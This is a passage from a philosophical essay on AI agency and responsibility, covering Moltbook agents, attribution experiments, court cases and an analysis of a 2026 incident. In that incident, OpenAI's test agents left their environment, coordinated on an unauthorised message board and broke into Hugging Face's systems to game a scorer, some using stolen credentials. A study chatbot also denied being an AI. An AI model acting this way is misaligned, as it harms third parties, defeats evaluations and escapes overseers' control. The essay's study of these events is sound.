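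People can also determine the content in advance. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a timer woke each agent every 20 minutes to carry out the same seven steps, starting with a check for replies to its own posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and concludes that such an agent is more like a "programmable persona" than an independent actor. That seems right when the owner specifies every opinion. The same study acknowledges that other owners may leave much unspecified. Their files don't select each post, just as the potter's standing instruction didn't select the letter.

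Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, and reported that none had begun with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the six first posters from their timing. Three were irregular and one was unclear. Four accounts picked at random from those Li classified would include no autonomous one about 51 per cent of the time (0.847 to the fourth power). Three irregular accounts out of four is also not far from the 55 per cent expected from a random pick.

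Li's other evidence comes from a shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of the total, which Li took as a sign that people had been sustaining the theme. But phrases about "my human" also fell almost fourfold, and Li attributes these to Moltbook's own suggestions to agents, so a fall does not always mean that people had been prompting the posts. Li also gives conflicting accounts of the restart, reporting in one place that human-influenced accounts returned first and in another that scheduled agents did. Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the reported start and end times are almost 68 hours apart. Li had no posts of confirmed origin against which to check the method.

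Even for a single account, it can be hard to separate what the program initiated from what came from its owner. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes eudaemon_0, an account that produced 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Nearly half its comments came within five seconds of the one before, so a program almost certainly sent the comments. The account wrote mostly about whether agents can trust one another, a subject that probably came from its other job, building a security tool for its owner. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studied what accounts claimed about their identity. It avoided part of the problem by limiting its conclusions to the text, since it had not checked that every account was non-human.

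Moltbook is far from being a group agent. In Li's data, about 94 per cent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and agents returned each other's comments in only about 1 per cent of cases. Four accounts, apparently working together, produced 32 per cent of all comments, nearly all of them on a single day. The agents read the same site, but their posts served no common aim. Describing the accounts separately explains almost everything that "the agents of Moltbook" did, including the new religion, which required only one account to announce it and others to copy it.

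### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their assigned environment, coordinated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent were copies of one unreleased research model. The investigators write freely of what agents believed and wanted, which makes the events easiest to follow but leaves open whether the agents literally had beliefs and desires.

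OpenAI had given each agent its own security puzzle and a rule that it must solve the puzzle by one particular method. Nobody gave the agents a joint task. But perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the puzzles could not be solved by that method, and the agents stuck on these faced the same problem of how to pass anyway. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would inspect how they had reached their answers. So they came to share the aim of finding out how the scorer worked, and this was their main reason for attacking Hugging Face.

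No such inspection existed. The agents could already produce answers that would have earned full marks. An observer who knew how the test was scored, and assumed only that the agents wanted to pass, would have expected them to submit these answers and stop. To predict the attack, the observer also had to know what the agents mistakenly believed. Dennett's intentional stance is useful in cases like this, where a false belief explains behavior that the facts alone do not. A realist would still want evidence of an internal state, and the investigators had only the agents' text and actions.

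The agents also divided up the work themselves. The one that had started the board was running low on computing allowance, so it passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same puzzle and a larger allowance. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed parts of theirs to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. Agents also appointed "owners" for shared jobs and let others veto a plan, but this worked unevenly. One agent waited for an absent owner, announced a countdown and took over only when nobody objected. Another went ahead with a risky proposal after allowing about 40 seconds for objections.

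Orders explain only part of the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Ninety-seven were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or the division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned them, was also one of the models in the incident. They worried that its labels were too charitable to the participants.

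Several agents gave up their own chances of success for the sake of the group. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its puzzle, then tried to put it off for two hours. After a second agent pressed it to keep the promise, the first agent wrote that it should honour what it had said, and it seems to have run the experiment. This resembles a commitment in Bratman's sense, because the plan survived a reason to drop it. It might also be an effect of the reminder, which gave the agent new text urging it to continue. Another agent dropped a similar plan after estimating that the risk to its own result outweighed the benefit.

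### Obedience and refusal

The *Social Europe* article takes the incident as proof that such systems have no real agency. It argues that the agents acted only to fulfil tasks that people had assigned. Real agents, it says, would have questioned absurd tasks and would have escaped to be free rather than to get a better mark. The article attributes the apparent sacrifices to training, in which developers had taught these models to work with copies of themselves.

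The agents did recognise that many of the puzzles were impossible. Expecting a real agent to want freedom also assumes that it would share a particular human desire. A monk who keeps to his cell is no less an agent for not trying to leave.

It is also unclear what the agents were obeying. They pursued a passing score, but they broke the explicit rule about method and defeated OpenAI's purpose, which was to measure their ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The security expert Bruce Schneier, speaking to Anadolu, compared such cases to a genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want. The comparison fits an agent that cheats to pass its own puzzle, but it fits less well when an agent fails its own puzzle to help others, which nobody had wished for. Training may explain the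 helpfulness, as one OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators, but then the aim came from training and not from the assigned task.

Ethan Mollick, who defines agency in *One Useful Thing* as the initiative to act, sees the incident as evidence that agents can organise themselves without being asked. He and the *Social Europe* article disagree less about what happened than about which part of an action matters. Mollick is impressed that the agents chose their acts and assigned their own roles, while the article emphasises that the goal came from people.

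The article's own test of agency is refusal, though. It reports that a minority of the agents refused, but Wijk and colleagues describe only one that declined to take part at all. In their paraphrase, it reasoned that another agent was doing something malicious and that it should stay out. A second agent would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when a fourth vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person.

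If any refusal can be dismissed as statistical variation, no language model could ever pass the article's test, and we learn nothing about these systems from it. But one refusal is also very little evidence. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it, many after noting that it was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Although the veto is poor evidence of good values, it is perhaps better evidence of responsiveness to reasons than the outright refusal, because the agent distinguished between deceiving a person and the intrusion, which it was willing to accept.

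### A group, or many copies

The message board comes closer to List's conditions than the blockchain, the market or Moltbook. Its users shared information, most of them pursued a common aim, and together these changed what they did. When one agent announced a pattern in some technical failures, others used their own records to show it was wrong. The coordinating agent lost interest in the attack after learning that Hugging Face's systems were probably not connected to the puzzles. Wijk and colleagues also think the group reached results that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, so describing each agent separately would leave something out.

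Other evidence counts against a group agent. No agent could make a decision that bound the others, agents ignored one another's instructions to wait, and some coordinators wanted different outcomes from the attack. Their agreement may also have come more from their shared weights than from the board. A thousand identical thermostats all switch on when the temperature drops, and nobody infers that they decided together. But the agents handed one another work, which thermostats do not do, so shared weights cannot be the whole explanation. It seems fair to say that many agents acted together, at least if each of them acted at all, and that they had begun to develop the procedures a group agent would need.

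CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company found similar behaviour had already emerged in its research environment in May. OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier message board, and agents then created a new one. A freak accident is therefore unlikely, but the second occurrence was not independent of the first, because the *Social Europe* article says that training had reinforced the behaviour in between. To find out what the shared aim depended on, researchers would have to rerun the test with only solvable puzzles, with no way for agents to communicate, or with a model that had never learned to collaborate.

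Explaining the refusal requires a different experiment. Researchers could restore the agent that declined to the moment before it did so and let it continue a hundred times. If it declined in 95 runs, something in its situation or its weights would account for the refusal, and they could start looking for the cause by changing what it had read. If it declined in only three, the refusal would be mostly due to chance. Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment because they had no access to the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either.

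## Whom people and courts treat as the one who acted

People usually decide who did something without running an experiment. A customer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may blame the chatbot, the company or herself, and a judge hearing her complaint must rule even though philosophers still disagree about whether chatbots can act. How strongly these decisions count as evidence about the machines depends on why people make them.

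### From triangles to chatbots

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. Nearly all the others described living beings, usually people, and many told a story in which the large triangle bullied the other two until they escaped.

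The right kind of movement is therefore enough to make people speak of aims. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts Justin Barrett's proposal that evolution made humans quick to detect agents because missing a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a windblown bush for one wastes only a little effort. If Barrett is right, false alarms should be common, and a strong impression of agency is only weak evidence of an agent. The students were not entirely wrong, though, because the movements reflected the purpose of the film-makers, Heider and Simmel, who had moved the shapes so that they seemed to chase one another.

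Words have a similar effect. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by putting the user's own words into stock questions, and he was astonished that people credited it with empathy. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that modern chatbots are different. With ELIZA, the impression of talking to someone soon fades, but with a language model it survives long conversations. The *Anthropomorphism* review answers that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. That is possible, but the impression faded with ELIZA because its replies hardly depended on what people meant. If the impression lasts with another system, we can at least rule out the simplest explanation of why that system seems to be an agent.

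### A month with Day

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied who seems to lead a conversation when people talk to the same chatbot for weeks. Their 22 participants, mostly in their twenties, exchanged an average of 168 messages with a companion called Day over nearly 26 days. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but Day's instructions were to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI.

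At the start of each session, one language model read the participant's whole chat history and wrote a profile of her and a list of goals for the conversation. A second model then wrote Day's replies with those goals in its input. The researchers also gave Day one of two strategies. "Vertical" Day stayed on a topic and asked probing questions, while "horizontal" Day changed the subject often and was instructed to get bored. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, and 18 participants encountered both.

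Each participant then had a three-stage interview. They first went through their own conversations and picked out striking moments, then read extracts from other people's conversations, and finally saw the profile, stored memories and goals behind Day's replies.

Half the participants said that Day sometimes felt as if it "had its own agenda", largely because it asked so many questions. One said that Day had more control and that she was merely responding. But participants took control too, for example by answering Day's questions with questions of their own. Twelve followed its suggestions, including a man who went to a bookshop with his girlfriend because Day had proposed it. Yun and colleagues conclude that participants and Day produced agency together, turn by turn, rather than either side simply having it.

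The participants who sensed an agenda were right that the conversation was being steered, because the written goals did shape Day's replies, but they were less good at identifying the source. Some attributed a change of strategy to Day "having an off day", when the researchers had switched the strategy. Another participant asked Day to say "partner" instead of "boyfriend", and its failure to do so came across as stubbornness, so a malfunction can evidently make a system seem more like an agent.

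All 22 participants saw their conversations differently after the researchers revealed the goals. One called Day the mastermind, and another said that nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to vacuum. But participants still said that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on", and 16 still credited it with adapting to them. Yun and colleagues call this pragmatic anthropomorphism, which means treating a machine socially while knowing what it is. The way people talk about a machine is therefore an unreliable guide to what they believe about it. Participants may have kept talking this way because it was useful. Anyone who thinks that Day "wants depth" will correctly expect another question.

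The study had no comparison group that talked to a version of Day without hidden goals. A plain chatbot that ended every reply with a question might have seemed to have an agenda too. The interviewers also asked whether Day felt more or less "agentic" after the reveal, which invited participants to use that vocabulary.

### How blame moves

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to judge an invented case in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story.

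| Version | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants' judgments of the AI and the user as causes differed moderately, by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. These judgments depended heavily on whether the AI had chosen the hacking, but hardly at all on whether it had also chosen the aim. The participants cared about how the act was selected, while many philosophers who deny that machines are agents care most about where the goal came from. But hacking was also the wrongful part of the story, so participants may have been responding to the wrongdoing. A version in which the user asks for something illegal but leaves the method open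 would help separate these explanations.

In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human chose to do it by hacking. Participants gave the human a causal rating of about 92, compared with 80 for an AI in the same position. When the instruction itself specified hacking, they rated the human as the greater cause whether the human gave the order or carried it out. They seem to have thought that only the human could have refused.

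The ratings also depended on who else was in the story. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly affected those of the AI. Another version split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's score as a cause then fell from 51 to 25, although she had done the same thing and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. Ratings that change this much with how the AI is described are a poor measure of who acted.

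*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports a similar shift in an experiment on a legal decision. The researchers randomly assigned 300 people to read about low, moderate or high AI involvement. On a seven-point scale, the AI's responsibility rating rose from 1.99 at low involvement to 4.76 at high involvement, while the human's fell from 5.56 to 3.87. The level of involvement accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in ratings of the AI and 39 per cent in ratings of the human. The AI's rating rose more than the human's fell, so participants were not just moving responsibility from one to the other.

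Responsibility is different from intention, and feelings about an outcome affect judgements of intention even when the agent is human. In a 2003 experiment by Joshua Knobe, people read about a company chairman who approves a plan purely for profit and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the plan harmed the environment, 82 per cent said he had done so intentionally, but when it helped, only 23 per cent did. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* found that emotional information about a robot can likewise make people judge it to be more intentional. A harmful outcome might therefore make a machine look more purposeful even if nothing inside it had changed.

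People are more sceptical when they talk about chatbots in general. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how users react when chatbots apologise, 39 per cent said that chatbots are only programmed code and cannot act independently, and 31 per cent pointed to the humans behind them. Participants still rated chatbots' agency as moderate on average. In the three experiments of *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed agent-like property more than its owner. This is hard to reconcile with the case in which Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more than its user. Perhaps the word "owner", unlike "user", reminds people of a duty to keep control.

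### Jurors who may not blame the machine

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, such as the deletion of a business's data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both their cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault at least once.

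Jurors who thought that everyday AI systems can plan and control themselves gave the AI little or no more fault than other jurors did (the correlation was 0.12, too weak to distinguish from zero). People can therefore blame a machine without believing that it is an agent. One juror gave the AI 35 per cent of the fault for deleting files, while noting that it could delete them only if the company's settings allowed it.

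The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given identical first answers responded quite differently.

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
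| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the machine's whole share to the company. Juror B raised everyone else's share in proportion. Juror C put little blame on the company and raised the shares of the victim and the user. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the 97 answers in which someone had blamed the AI and found that the victim, the user or both ended up with a larger share in 73 per cent of them. Proportional scaling like juror B's explains much of this, but in 27 per cent of the answers where they could make the comparison, the victim or user gained more than scaling would produce. Nobody answered the first question twice under the same rules, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency.

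Victims usually receive less compensation when they are assigned a larger share of the fault. If the machine cannot be held at fault, the injured person can therefore receive less, unless another rule assigns the machine's share to the company.

### Where the law places the act

When judges and legislators have had to decide whose act a machine's output was, they have generally looked for a person or a company. One influential case began in April 2017, when a fault at the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cut its software off from outside prices. A trading program owned by the firm B2C2 then sold ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the market rate, because its programmer had set an extreme price for times when there were too few orders to calculate a normal one. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

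In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 had taken advantage of it. But software had made the trades on both sides, and no human had been thinking about them at the time. A majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that when a program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, a court should ask what its programmer knew from the writing of the program until the contract was made. B2C2's programmer had not set his price expecting to exploit someone's mistake, so the contracts stood. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, which was surely that something had gone badly wrong.

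The majority's rule gives a clear answer for a program like B2C2's, whose programmer chose the price himself. It would be less helpful with the potter's assistant, because the engineers who trained the model knew nothing about her kiln and she didn't know about the letter. The judge who first heard the Quoine case had left open how the law should treat a system that could be said to have a mind of its own.

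In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. This contradicted the airline's policy, and Air Canada refused to pay. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal also did not need to settle whether the chatbot had acted, since it only had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care that its information was accurate.

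The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) is a template from the United Nations' trade law commission that countries can adopt. It lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. If the potter's assistant had ordered the part and offered £4,000 for something worth £40, the order would count as the potter's even though it surprised her. But the engineer could not rely on it if she could not reasonably have expected such an order and he knew, or ought to have known, that she did not expect it.

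Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. The statute leaves open whether AI systems are ever autonomous.

In March 2025, a US federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register copyright in a picture whose owner, Stephen Thaler, had named his machine as its only author. The judges relied on the copyright statute, whose rules about an author's lifetime and heirs make sense only for humans. In *Mobley v Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued a company whose software screens candidates for employers. The judge let the claim proceed in 2024, partly because the software seemed to take part in hiring decisions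 rather than mechanically apply the employers' criteria. In May 2025, she let other older applicants join the claim. But in law an agent is someone with authority to act for another, and the possible agent in this case was Workday, not its software.

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is closer to the potter's case, because it concerns an AI agent that shops on Amazon's website for its users. The companies disagreed about whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. In March 2026, a federal judge sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage, and Perplexity appealed.

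These rules do not imply that the law denies that machines act. An employer often has to pay for what an employee did, even though the employee acted. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury gave 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to his employer. The court added the two shares together, and the total of 64 per cent was high enough that the employer could have to pay everyone's share. A court could treat an AI system like that employee and charge its share to the company. It could also treat the system as a defective product, as the European Union's new rules do for AI products released from 9 December 2026. The company might have to pay the same amount under either approach, although only the first compares the system to a worker.

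Roman law treated slaves as property and often held owners liable for contracts their slaves negotiated, yet the slaves were plainly agents. Conversely, maritime law lets people with certain claims sue a ship itself, though nobody thinks the ship did anything on purpose. Legal attribution therefore cannot show whether the potter's assistant started the letter.

### Agency as something people ascribe

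Tollon would question the idea that courts and experimenters are dealing with a different matter from philosophers. In *Artificial Systems*, he argues that agency is something people ascribe, not something they discover in the world, and that when they ascribe it they are interested in whether someone is responsible. He thinks we should ask what reasons we have for wanting to know whether a machine is an agent, and how such machines should fit into our lives, instead of looking for the metaphysical conditions of agency.

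Tollon sees several advantages in this approach. It puts practical questions first and connects the philosophy of action to the debate about responsibility gaps, which are cases where a machine causes harm and nobody seems responsible. It also directs attention to the institutions around a machine as well as its hardware. On this view, the tribunal in *Moffatt* could reach a sensible decision without a theory of chatbots because it knew the purpose of its inquiry.

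But people often ascribe agency where responsibility is not at issue. A toddler who empties a drawer and a dog that digs up a flowerbed are both doing something, yet neither is responsible in the way an adult is. Someone with no interest in blame may also want to know whether a system acted, perhaps to predict what it will do next.

Ascriptions can also be mistaken. In the 1970s, a team led by the psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim and at first believed that he was producing sentences. When Terrace studied the video recordings, he found that Nim had mostly been repeating signs his teachers had just made. The first description was wrong given the evidence, even though the purpose of the question had not changed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares this research with current studies of AI "scheming" and argues that many of these studies describe models in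 mental terms that their findings do not support. In one such study, models read transcripts of conversations and identified which ones came from tests at a rate better than chance. The researchers called this "evaluation awareness", but recognising a test in a transcript is different from realising that one is taking a test.

Tollon could reply that his view allows for mistakes, such as holding something responsible when doing so serves no purpose. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes facts about the machine relevant again. Holding an employee responsible makes sense partly because she can understand a complaint and change what she does. People have to find out whether an AI system can do the same. Keshet would add that if a system's agency consists only in what people attribute to it, that agency resembles derived intentionality, which also depends on outside users and their practices.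 Tollon may accept this comparison, since he denies that there is a further kind of agency to discover.

His view works best for choices that the facts leave open. Two societies could agree about everything the assistant did at 07:04 and still choose different rules for who must pay if it orders the wrong part. Neither would be wrong about the assistant, though one rule might be fairer or prevent more harm.

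### Arguments over the word "agent"

Some writers think that calling AI systems agents protects the organisations behind them. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that the label diverts attention from the companies and authorities that program, buy and deploy these systems for their own purposes. He attributes the systems' results mainly to design decisions, including the decision to use random numbers. When a system fails, its makers adjust it, which he takes as a further sign that it is a tool.

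The argument about who deserves blame is stronger than the argument about what the system is. Employers also retrain staff who make mistakes. No engineer at OpenAI decided that its test agents should break into Hugging Face, so calling the break-in a "design decision" is misleading. OpenAI could still be responsible, as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite she never planned.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether describing an AI as an agent shifts blame among 122 American students. Half of the story's versions said that "Dr. A.I." "tried" to give good advice and "made an error", while the other half described it as something a company had designed. The average responsibility ratings hardly differed. The AI scored about 50 out of 100 with one kind of wording and 49 with the other,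 and the company scored 72 when the story presented the AI as an agent and 69 when it did not.

Petersen and Almor did find effects in a statistical model that accounted for the students' experience with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the wording made it an agent, and the company received less responsibility under that wording. The second result is hard to reconcile with the averages, which point slightly the other way. The experiment therefore gives Rehak's claim only limited support. Nguyen and colleagues' findings on jurors complicate the claim further. Telling jurors that a machine cannot be at fault often led them to assign more blame to the victim or the user as well as to the company, and sometimes to the victim or the user instead.

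Facal reports Cossette-Lefebvre's worry that the word "agent" encourages people to see AI systems as more human than they are. At the same symposium, Alexis Morin-Martel warned that as machines become harder to tell from humans, someone may start to suspect that a stranger writing to her is not an agent at all, and then ignore or manage a real person as if he were an object. If the engineer had dismissed the potter's letter as automatic junk, he might have done the same with the next letter from a human customer. Avoiding the word "agent" would not prevent this, because the suspicion comes from how well the machines write.

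Refusing to speak of agents can also make risks easier to miss. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* says that describing language models as having beliefs and aims is often useful in practice. Such descriptions can go wrong, because a model may treat an account of a situation as a cue to play a role, so an experimenter who tries to change its beliefs may change only the role it is playing. Even so, people who think of the potter's assistant only as a text generator may not ask what it will do if the engineer fails to reply. If they think of it as trying to get a part, they will ask whether it might write to ten more strangers or spend the potter's money, and can restrict its tools in advance.

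Symposium participants disagreed about which drawback is greater. Some thought that talk of agency helps convey the dangers of advanced AI, while others thought it obscures more immediate problems in how institutions deploy these systems. The *Anthropomorphism* review proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence while humans set its objectives and limits. The term would usually suit the assistant, but it fits less well when a system pursues an aim that nobody specified, and prediction matters most in those cases.

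An incident report can avoid much of the difficulty by describing the assistant's actions and people's roles separately. It can say that the assistant searched for the part, chose the engineer and sent the letter, and then name who gave it access to the mail program, who wrote its instructions and who could have stopped it. Readers can use the account of the assistant's actions to predict what the system will do next, and the account of people's roles to decide who should answer for the incident.
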